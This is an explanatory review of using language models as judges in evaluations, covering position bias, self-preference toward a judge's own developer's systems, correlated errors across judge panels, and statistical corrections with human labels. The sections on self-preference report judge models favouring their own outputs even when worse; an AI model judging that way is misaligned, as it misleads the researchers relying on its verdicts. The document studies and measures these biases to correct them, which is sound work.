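On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human label on 78.8% to 85.1% of comparisons, excluding those that humans called ties. Kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, from 0.616 to 0.898 on RewardBench, and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Judges that look similar on MT-Bench therefore differ much more when one answer is correct and the other is not. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

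The researchers tested 17 of the judges for consistency by repeating each judgment three to five times and swapping the order of the answers. The table lists seven of these judges. Test-retest reliability measures agreement between repeated runs, corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1.

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Changed after swap, MT-Bench | Changed after swap, JudgeBench |
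|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.396 | 0.325 | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |

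On average, the 17 judges changed 9.9% of their verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench when the order of the answers was swapped. Only one answer in each JudgeBench pair is correct, so a judge that changes its choice must be wrong in one of the two orders. GPT-4o-mini could have been right in both orders on at most 62% of the pairs. A team that had checked GPT-4o-mini only on MT-Bench would have expected its verdicts to change far less often.

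Norman and colleagues also report net position bias for all 21 judges, which they define as how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A low value can be misleading because preferences for the first and second positions cancel out. Minimax M2.7 had a net bias of 0.020, but 18.1% of its verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. Some of those changes were probably random, since Minimax M2.7 also had the lowest test-retest reliability.

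The net bias figures may also be unreliable. Without ties, net bias can never exceed half the share of changed verdicts. In the worked example, 20% of the verdicts changed and the first answer won 60% of the time, which gives a net bias of 0.10, exactly at the limit. For Qwen 3 8B, however, the published net bias almost equals the full share of changed verdicts. Ties may have distorted the published values, or the calculation may differ from the stated definition. The shares of changed verdicts are therefore safer to use.

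The correlation between length and verdict, the study's measure of verbosity bias, was at most 0.010. All these results come from one prompt template and English text. The researchers also switched off or limited reasoning in most of the models that normally reason before they answer, so the figures could be different with reasoning on.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Norman and colleagues propose a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol that requires both repeated runs and swapping the order of the answers, because repeated runs alone would miss a position bias like Qwen 3 8B's.

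A judge that passes both checks may still make the same mistake every time. GPT-5.4 was wrong on 18.8% of the JudgeBench pairs, but only 10.5% of its verdicts changed after a swap. Even if every change accounted for an error, it would still have been wrong in both orders on about 8% of the pairs. Under the MT-Bench rule, those errors would have counted as clear wins.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders. In 14 of the 20 judgments, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers in the prompt misled it. The failures fell to 3 of 20 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and included its solution in the prompt as a reference.

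In another test, 23 answers were padded by repeating the items of a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. Swapping the order of the answers would not correct this error.

### Ties

When a judge picks different winners in the two orders, the result is effectively a tie, even though the judge didn't declare one, and papers count these ties differently. Suppose that in a 100-question comparison, system A wins 48 consistent verdicts, system B wins 32, and 20 are inconsistent. Dropping the inconsistent verdicts gives A a win rate of 60%, while counting each as half a win gives 58%. Reporting A's wins as a share of all questions gives 48%, which looks like a loss to readers who don't know about the ties. A paper should report the number of wins for each system and the number of inconsistent verdicts,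 so that readers can calculate whichever rate they want.

Scoring rules can also give different results when the judge prefers A in one order and declares a tie in the other. Under the MT-Bench rule, the result is a tie because A did not win twice. *Distill, Debate, Discover* counts the wins from both orders and records a tie only if they are equal, so A would win one to zero.

It also helps to separate inconsistent verdicts from ties that the judge declares in both orders. A tie in both orders means the judge found the answers equal, whereas an inconsistent verdict is unusable. The prompt affects how often each occurs. Gu and colleagues describe formats with two options (A or B), three options (A, B or tie) and four options (A, B, both good or both bad). With only two options, a judge that finds the answers equal has to pick one, and it may well pick by position.

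Ties account for much of the disagreement between judges and people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators gave the same verdict on 63.7% of 150 comparisons and chose opposite winners on only 10%. In the remaining comparisons, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. If a paper reports only one of these figures, the same judge can look mediocre or excellent depending on which one it is.

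Researchers can avoid forced ties by estimating the effect of position statistically. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking, gives each system a strength. Adding a term for position gives:

log-odds that the first answer wins = strength of first system − strength of second system + position effect

*DIAL* (2026) builds on models of this kind to combine several judges with a limited number of human comparisons. In the worked example with a random order, the estimated strengths would be about equal and the position effect would be about 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance that the judge prefers the first answer. The method uses every verdict and doesn't need both orders for every question. But a single position effect assumes that the judge's bias is the same for all questions, and in MT-Bench it was far larger on humanities questions than on mathematics.

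### Cost

Judging in both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge. The six models in MT-Bench form 15 pairs, so 80 questions of two turns each require 2,400 comparisons and 4,800 calls. Direct scoring of the same answers would need 960. For 20 systems, judging all pairs in both orders takes 380 calls per question, while direct scoring takes 20.

A team with a fixed budget may prefer to spend the second call on a new question, since more questions reduce the uncertainty of the win rate. It can randomize the order of answers in every pair and judge only a random sample in both orders. If the true inconsistency rate is 20%, a sample of 500 comparisons estimates it to within about 3.5 percentage points. *Ideation Arena* used 500 comparisons per judge for its order check. However, the team won't know which verdicts outside the sample depended on the order.

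### Direct scoring

Direct scoring does not need this safeguard, because there is no second answer to swap. But in MT-Bench, GPT-4's direct scores produced more ties than its pairwise verdicts and, with ties included, matched human votes less often (60% of the time compared with 66%).

Position bias can persist when a judge scores two answers instead of picking a winner, if both answers are in the same prompt. The judges in Wang and colleagues' experiment gave each answer its own score and were still extremely sensitive to order. When Zheng and colleagues changed their prompt to ask for two scores instead of a winner, GPT-4's consistency fell from 65.0% to 51.2%. Comparisons that use scores therefore also need to be run in both orders.

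True direct scoring also has order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that judges favor score options in certain positions in the rubric's list, and that the order of the criteria matters when a prompt contains several. Swapping answers can't detect these effects. The equivalent check is to vary the order of the score options so that each score appears equally often in each position, then average the results. For a scale of 1 to 5, that takes at least five versions of the prompt, so a thorough check can require more judge calls per answer in direct scoring than in a pairwise comparison.

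## Repeating the comparison with a judge from another developer

The usual safeguard against self-preference is to repeat the whole comparison with a judge from another developer and check whether the conclusion still holds. Swapping the order of the answers does not remove this bias.

Suppose system A comes from OpenAI and system B from Anthropic, and each judge adds five points to the win rate of its own developer's system. Five points is realistic, since Awuni and colleagues measured family preferences of 3.4 to 8.4 points. If the systems are equally good, a GPT judge gives A 55% of the wins and a Claude judge gives it 45%, so the conclusion reverses. If A's true win rate is 58%, the two judges give it 63% and 53%. A leads even under the judge biased against it, so self-preference can't explain its lead. The test can also reject a real but small lead. If A's true win rate is 53%, the Claude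 judge gives it 48%.

### Self-preference and panels of judges

Most of the reasoning behind this safeguard comes from two 2024 papers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 choose between their own news summaries and summaries by other models or people, showing each pair in both orders. If two models judge each other's work by the same standard, the probabilities they give to their own summaries should add up to 1, whichever model writes better, but the total was above 1 for every pair of models. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and the versions that were better at recognising them also favoured them more. They don't claim to have proved that recognition causes the preference.

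Familiar wording may partly cause the family effect. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for the probability each judge assigned to the text of the competing answers, the effect shrank by 61%. If familiarity explains the effect, two developers that train on similar text may produce judges with similar preferences.

A judge model sometimes prefers its own outputs because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that this accounts for much of the self-preference of capable models, but that harmful self-preference, where a judge favors its own output even though it is worse, persisted particularly on items that the judge itself handled badly. If a system's lead disappears under a second judge, the first judge may have been biased, or the second may have failed to detect a real difference.

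The other paper, *Replacing Judges with Juries* by Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller judges from different families. The panel consisted of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 and Command R, a model from Cohere, where the researchers worked. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's kappa with human graders was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. On Arena-Hard, the panel's ranking of systems was also closer than GPT-4's to the ranking from human votes, with a tau of 0.778 against 0.667. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters ranked it fourth. The panel cost less than a seventh as much to run as GPT-4.

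Some of the panel's advantage came from GPT-4 being a poor judge under that prompt. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set of questions from 0.627 to 0.725. Haiku alone reached 0.749 on that set and slightly beat the panel on the third.

A panel combines its members' verdicts into one result, which can hide their disagreements. The result also depends on which judges are on the panel. Awuni and colleagues found that panel composition changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across families. Repeating the comparison with a separate judge keeps the judges' results apart, so readers can see where they differ.

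### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

Researchers need human verdicts on the same comparisons to test whether a conclusion is more likely to be right once a second developer's judge has confirmed it. Han and Kim preregistered such a test, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the judges' verdicts. They took 4,000 comparisons, or battles, from Chatbot Arena, each with one user's vote for a winner. The battles covered nine systems and 33 of the 36 possible pairs, with about 120 battles per pair. Five judges from three developers compared the answers in both orders under the MT-Bench rule.

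The last column of the table shows how much more generous each judge was than the voters towards its own developer's systems, relative to other developers' systems. Luna's figure is within the margin of error.

| Judge | Developer | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Consistent across orders | Own-developer preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.20 | 0.67 | 89.4% | +17 points |
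| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.22 | 0.67 | 87.6% | +13 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.27 | 0.89 | 83.0% | −14 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.05 | 0.17 | 78.5% | −4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 0.30 | 0.89 | 85.8% | +19 points |

The median kappa was 0.22. It is low partly because Han and Kim kept only votes that picked a winner, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. If the votes split about evenly between the first and second answer, Sonnet's kappa of 0.22 means it matched roughly 64% of the votes when it picked a winner. By the same calculation, Haiku matched about 69% and Luna about 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

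Han and Kim had predicted that the rankings would change little anyway, with a median tau above 0.8, but the median was 0.67. Checking both orders would not have identified the judges closest to the voters. Opus was the most consistent of the five judges, but its ranking was further from the voters' ranking than Haiku's was.

### Where the gain in precision came from

For the replication test, Han and Kim used the 23 pairs of systems on which the human votes favoured one system by a statistically significant margin. A judge's result on a pair counted as a conclusion if its margin was significant, and a conclusion counted as replicated if two judges from different developers both produced it. Precision is the share of conclusions that match the human one, and coverage is the share of the 23 pairs that have a conclusion. The researchers used one low-cost model from each developer to avoid mixing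 up the effects of developer and model size.

| Source of the conclusion | Matches the human conclusion | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 22 of 23 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Luna alone | 7 of 14 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Flash-Lite alone | 22 of 23 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 35% |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 35% |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 22 of 23 | 0.96 | 100% |

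Average precision rose from 0.80 for single judges to 0.90 for replicated conclusions, as Han and Kim had predicted. All of the gain came from Luna. Haiku and Flash-Lite both matched the human conclusion on the same 22 pairs and got the one remaining pair wrong, so requiring them to agree changed nothing.

Whether replication helps depends on which judge the team starts with. A team that starts with Luna has 14 conclusions, half of them wrong. If it keeps only those that Haiku confirms, it drops six of the seven wrong conclusions and none of the right ones, which raises precision from 0.50 to 0.88.

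A team that starts with Haiku has 23 conclusions, of which 22 are right. If it keeps only those that Luna confirms, it loses 15 right conclusions, nine because Luna's margin was too small to count and six because Luna favoured the other system. Haiku's one wrong conclusion remains because Luna made the same mistake. Precision falls from 0.96 to 0.88, and about two thirds of the comparisons no longer have a conclusion. Neither team can tell which position it is in without human labels.

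Adding the third developer's judge would not have caught the remaining error, since all three judges made it. More verdicts would not have made Luna reliable either. On all but one of the 23 pairs where the human win rate was at least 10 points from an even split, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably matched the direction of the human preference with only 25 verdicts. Luna failed to do so on 16 of these pairs with up to 100 verdicts. Han and Kim connect this pattern to a theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues on the limits of judge labels.

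These results come from a small preprint, and the gain in precision depends on a single judge. The 95% interval for that gain, from 0.05 to 0.19, does not account for uncertainty from the choice of judges. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, so its poor results may reflect that setting more than the model. With reasoning on, Luna might have agreed with the other judges, leaving replication nothing to filter out.

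The registered plan included a sixth judge, an open-weight model from a fourth organisation. Han and Kim dropped it after seeing the results from the three Anthropic judges, explaining that they had not opened the extra hosting account it needed. Nothing suggests that they dropped it to improve the result, but keeping it would have raised the number of cross-developer pairings from three to six, so the average could have been quite different.

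In this study, "wrong" means that a judge contradicted the voters, and voters can prefer the worse answer. Opus and Sonnet matched the votes less closely than the cheaper Haiku. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual users do, but they can't test this with their data. If they are right, some of the conclusions counted against the larger judges may be correct.

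### Preferences that cross company lines

The argument for using a judge from a second developer rests on the assumption that each judge favours its own developer's systems, so that the two biases work against each other. Han and Kim's results fit this assumption poorly. Luna, an OpenAI model, scored Anthropic's systems about 25 points higher than the voters did, compared with 10 points for Opus and 7 for Sonnet. A team that used Opus to judge an Anthropic system against a Google one, and then confirmed the result with Luna, would have used two judges from different developers that both favoured Anthropic.

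Haiku and Flash-Lite also come from different developers, but their scores differed from the voters' in nearly the same way. Both scored Anthropic's systems 10 or 11 points lower than the voters did, and Google's and OpenAI's systems higher. This similarity makes their agreement on all 23 pairs less impressive.

All five judges scored systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did, so no combination of these judges could have exposed the shared preference. The judges may be biased against those companies' models, or the voters may have been too generous to them.

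### Correlated errors

If two judges made their mistakes independently, agreement between them would be strong evidence that they were right. Suppose each judge is wrong 20% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on 4% of questions, and when they agreed they would be right about 94% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every question and still be right only 80% of the time.

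In Han and Kim's data, all three low-cost judges contradicted the voter on 15.8% of the battles where each picked a winner. If their disagreements with voters had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. Some of the excess must come from the votes, because when a user picks an answer that most people would reject, every competent judge contradicts that user. With one vote per battle, the researchers couldn't separate such votes from errors that the judges shared.

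*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026), an analysis by the company behind Chatbot Arena, has the same problem. It reports that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. As Han and Kim summarise it, twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026 and agreed with each other far more often than with the human voter. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Perfect agreement was never possible, because people also disagree with each other. In the MT-Bench study, two humans picked the same winner in 81% of the cases where both picked one. But 60.6% is close to an even split, so a unanimous verdict from the twelve judges is poor evidence of what a particular user will prefer.

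Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reduced the noise in the human reference by using items with 100 human labels each. Nine judges from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the human majority, and measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. A standard formula from survey statistics converts that correlation into a number of independent votes:

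effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if r is 0, and as one if r is 1. Kohli measured an r of 0.39, so the nine judges count as about 2.2 independent votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise the count above about 2.6.

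All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that label was wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Having the judges reason step by step before answering made their errors more correlated.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and the majority label on these may be only the more popular of two reasonable readings. This may exaggerate the problem, but the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, where the correct choice doesn't depend on a vote.

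Choosing the second judge from another developer made little difference on the sentence task. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between two judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. By the formula, two judges from the same family count as about 1.39 votes, and two from different families count as 1.44. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

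Family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping products. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, so two judges from one family were equivalent to 1.31 independent votes, and two from different families to 1.49. Choosing a second judge from another developer was clearly worthwhile there, although that judge still added only about half a vote.

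The two studies also differ on whether a panel beats its best member. Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, by 84.2% to 77.7% on one, whereas the *SynthAVE* panel beat every individual judge. A majority vote helps less when one judge is much better than the rest, because the weaker judges can outvote it when they share the same mistakes. Finding the best judge requires human labels or known answers, so a team without either may still do better with a panel than with a judge picked at random.

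*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists shared bias, memorised rules of thumb and a common preference for certain answer positions as possible sources of correlated errors. Judging the answers in both orders can remove the position preference before the judges are compared, so the two safeguards work better together.

### Using a second judge without human labels

When the second judge contradicts the first, a team without human labels learns that its conclusion depends on the judge, but not which judge is right. The team should not drop the claim automatically, because Luna contradicted Haiku on six pairs and was wrong, by the voters' standard, on all six. It should publish both results and separate contradictions from cases where the second judge found no clear winner, since more questions may settle the latter.

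When the judges agree, the team can rule out explanations specific to the first judge, such as an unusual reaction to its prompt or a preference that the second judge doesn't share, but not an error that both judges make. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored the diagnoses of ten models for 300 patients, and agreed so closely that it hardly mattered whether the researchers used the mean or the median of their scores. Yet the judges were consistently stricter than panels of medical experts when the researchers compared their scores with 300 from the panels. If the judges were equally strict with every model, the ranking would be unaffected, but any estimate of how well the models diagnose patients would be too low.

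Agreement from a second judge is stronger evidence when the judge comes from the losing system's developer rather than the winner's, provided that it favours its own developer's systems. Some judges, such as Haiku, do the opposite. Teams should name the second judge before they see any results, because a team that tries several and reports only the one that agreed can find support for almost any close comparison.

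Han and Kim conclude that replication works better as a screen for unreliable judges than as a substitute for human validation. They recommend using a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task. If Haiku matches about 69% of votes and Luna about 54%, as estimated above, about 200 votes would usually be enough to tell them apart.

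## Correcting judge scores with human labels and stating the uncertainty

Researchers can use human labels to estimate how often a judge errs and to correct its score for those errors. The method comes from medicine, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed in 1978 how to estimate the share of people with a disease from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to judges that label each answer correct or incorrect.

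### From the raw score to the true accuracy

The correction uses four quantities:

- θ, the true accuracy: the share of a system's answers that humans would call correct
- p, the raw score: the share that the judge calls correct
- q1, the judge's sensitivity: the share of truly correct answers that it labels correct
- q0, the judge's specificity: the share of truly incorrect answers that it labels incorrect

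The judge's acceptances include correct answers, which make up q1θ of the total, and incorrect answers that it let through, which make up (1 − q0)(1 − θ). Adding them gives:

p = q1θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ) = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Suppose a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9 accepts 600 of 1,000 answers. The raw score is 0.60, and the corrected accuracy is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. If 500 answers are correct, the judge accepts 450 of them and 150 of the 500 incorrect ones, which gives the observed 600.

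The same judge overstates any accuracy below 0.75 and understates any accuracy above it. For example, a system that is right 95% of the time would score only 0.87. The judge also shrinks the differences between systems, so two systems whose true accuracies differ by 10 points differ by only 6 in the raw scores. This factor of 0.6 is q0 + q1 − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, in which case the scores cannot be corrected.

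### The interval around a corrected score

Researchers have to estimate q0 and q1 from a calibration set, and errors in those estimates carry over to the corrected score. Lee and colleagues account for them with this formula:

variance of corrected score = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here n is the number of test answers the judge scored, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of calibration items that humans labelled incorrect and correct, respectively.

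Suppose the calibration set in the example has 100 items of each class. The terms in the square brackets are 0.00024, 0.000525 and 0.000225, which add up to 0.00099. Dividing by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.00275 and a standard error of 0.052, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. The usual interval around the raw score, which doesn't account for the judge's errors, runs from 0.57 to 0.63. It is less than a third as wide and doesn't contain the corrected estimate of 0.50.

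More judge calls would narrow the interval very little. About three quarters of the variance comes from the calibration set, so even with unlimited test answers the interval would be about 0.41 to 0.59.

The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend also includes a small adjustment for limited samples, which barely changes the result in this example. They simulated a judge with the same error rates 10,000 times for each of 21 values of the true accuracy. Their interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out.

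With the same judge, a very large test set and a raw score of 0.3, Lee and colleagues say that about 200 calibration items bring the interval's width below 0.1. This case is unusually easy because 0.3 corrects to an accuracy of zero and the interval can't extend below zero. Even so, their formula gives an interval of about 0 to 0.13 for 100 items of each class, so the 200 may refer to each class rather than the total. At a raw score of 0.60, an interval 0.1 wide requires about 640 items.

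The correction also works for rating scales, but a six-grade scale requires estimating 30 error rates instead of two. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that overused the middle grades of a paper-review scale. With 200 calibration items, the correction moved the grade counts closer to their true values but made most of them several times more variable.

### Corrected win rates on Chatbot Arena

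Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4.1-mini estimated the win rates of six models. They calibrated on a random tenth of the human-labelled pairs, corrected the scores on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the trials. But the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, while the true win rates of the top two models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, were only 0.06 apart.

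They then checked how often other judges put all six models in the right order.

| Judge | Share of pairs used for calibration | Ranking fully correct, raw scores | Ranking fully correct, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction made GPT-4.1's rankings worse when the calibration set was small. Its raw scores were already nearly in the right order, and the noise from estimating its error rates did more harm than the remaining bias. A team that corrects its scores should therefore publish the raw ones too.

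A team with 200 human labels could also skip the judge and have people mark 200 of the system's answers. In the worked example, this gives an interval of 0.43 to 0.57, which is narrower than the 0.40 to 0.60 from the same number of labels plus 1,000 judge calls. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the corrected judge can give a narrower interval than human labels alone, and the requirement is stricter for systems with very high or very low accuracy. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried on Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of answer pairs with human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

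The corrected judge still has an advantage over human marking if its error rates stay the same, because the team can reuse the 200 calibration labels for every later system instead of starting the human marking again each time.

### Reusing a calibration set for a second system

Suppose a second system gets a raw score of 0.54 from the same judge. With the same error rates, its corrected score is 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40, compared with 0.50 for the first system. If each system answered 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.17, so the first system looks clearly better.

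Now suppose the first system writes more persuasive wrong answers, and the judge's specificity on them is only 0.6. The system's corrected accuracy is then (0.60 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40, and the gap between the two systems disappears. The reported interval would not reflect this, because it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both systems.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error. If researchers correct system A with a calibration set from system B, then with enough data the corrected score for A is off by:

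bias = [θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / J

Here θ is A's true accuracy, each difference is A's value minus B's, and J is Youden's J for the judge on system B. In the example, θ is 0.40, the sensitivities are equal and the specificity is 0.1 lower for A, so the bias is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.10, which equals the false gap. With a weaker judge whose J is 0.3, the same difference in specificity would produce a bias of 0.20.

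### Prediction-powered inference

A way around this is to collect human labels for every system. In prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of a system's answers, and researchers use the sample to measure how far the judge's average differs from the human one:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (human label − judge label) on the labelled answers

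Suppose the judge accepts 60% of the first system's 1,000 unlabelled answers. On another 200 answers, the judge accepts 120 and people accept 100. The human acceptance rate on those 200 is 0.10 lower than the judge's, so the corrected estimate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. A refined version, PPI++, also adjusts how much weight the judge gets. If the judge is useless, its weight falls to near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

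The table compares the methods on the worked example, with 200 human labels each.

| Method | 95% interval | Labels for ten systems |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.43 to 0.57 | 2,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.40 to 0.60 | 200, if the error rates stay the same |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.43 to 0.57 | 2,000 |
| PPI++ | 0.44 to 0.56 | 2,000 |

PPI++ gives the narrowest interval, but it needs separate labels for each system, so evaluating ten systems takes ten times as many labels as evaluating one. Fiedler shows that this requirement is unavoidable. If researchers reuse one calibration set across systems, an unbiased version of PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction and is just as sensitive to differences in the judge's error rates.

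Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because prediction-powered inference fails when the calibration answers are easier or harder than the test answers. Suppose the system is 50% accurate on the test set but only 25% of the calibration answers are correct. With the judge from the example, basic prediction-powered inference would estimate the system's accuracy at 40%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 50%, provided that the judge's error rates on correct and on incorrect answers are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length or style between the sets could break this assumption.

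The choice therefore depends on what is likely to change between the calibration and test answers. The Rogan-Gladen correction is safer if only the share of correct answers changes. If the judge's error rates change with the system, as Fiedler's experiments suggest they do, labels from each system are safer.

### Two models on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler first simulated pairs of systems with a true gap of 5 points. When the judge's J was 0.3 on one system and 0.6 on the other, correcting both with a shared calibration set gave a larger bias than leaving the scores uncorrected, and the corrected intervals contained the true gap less often. With separate calibration, the PPI++ intervals contained the true gap close to the nominal 95% of the time.

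The real data came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark whose answer key gives the true accuracy. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration.

The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points. The shared calibration set contains only Qwen's answers. The last two columns use labels for both models, which requires twice as many labels.

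| Subject | Judge | True lead | Raw scores | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.3 |

In biology, shared calibration made Gemma 3 appear far behind Qwen when it was actually ahead. With Mistral Large as the judge, the 95% interval for the difference was −49 to −19 points, so readers would have had no reason to doubt the result. Both judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4, rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct biology answers but no more than 3% of Qwen's. Self-preference can't explain this, because Gemma 4 rejected Gemma 3's correct answers about as often as Mistral Large did, even though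 Gemma 3 is from its own family.

Separate calibration removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to be useful, from −64 to +53 points with Mistral Large. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated the winner's lead almost threefold, and its intervals excluded the true value. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies mainly on the human-labelled questions, and Gemma 3 may have done well on those by chance.

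A comparison can also be right when both scores are badly wrong. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw scores put Gemma 3's accuracy at 72% and Qwen's at 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The errors cancelled, so Gemma 3's estimated lead of 2.5 points was almost exactly right. A reader who saw only the lead could not tell that both accuracy estimates were more than double the true figures.

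These results come from two models and a few subjects, and the task may have made the judges look worse than they were. The answer key recorded whether the final letter was right, but the judges assessed the reasoning. If a model reached the right letter through bad reasoning and a judge rejected the answer, as instructed, the analysis counted that as an error.

### Diagnostics to publish

Fiedler asks authors to publish the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with confidence intervals. When comparing systems, they should also report the difference in J (ΔJ) and its interval. Readers also need to know whether the scores are raw or corrected, whether the systems shared a calibration set, how large it was, and which sources of randomness the intervals cover. If the diagnostics look bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the estimator with the most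 favourable result.

A ΔJ near zero is not enough to justify shared calibration. In maths, the ΔJ intervals included zero for both judges, yet the shared correction still produced a lead that didn't exist. ΔJ can also be near zero when the bias is large, because a drop in specificity and a rise in sensitivity cancel in J but not in the bias formula.

On the engineering questions with Mistral Large, specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, a difference clearly outside the margin of error, while sensitivity was slightly higher. The interval for ΔJ included zero, but shared calibration gave Gemma 3 a lead of 21 points when the true lead was about 1. Sensitivity and specificity for each system are therefore more useful to readers than ΔJ alone.

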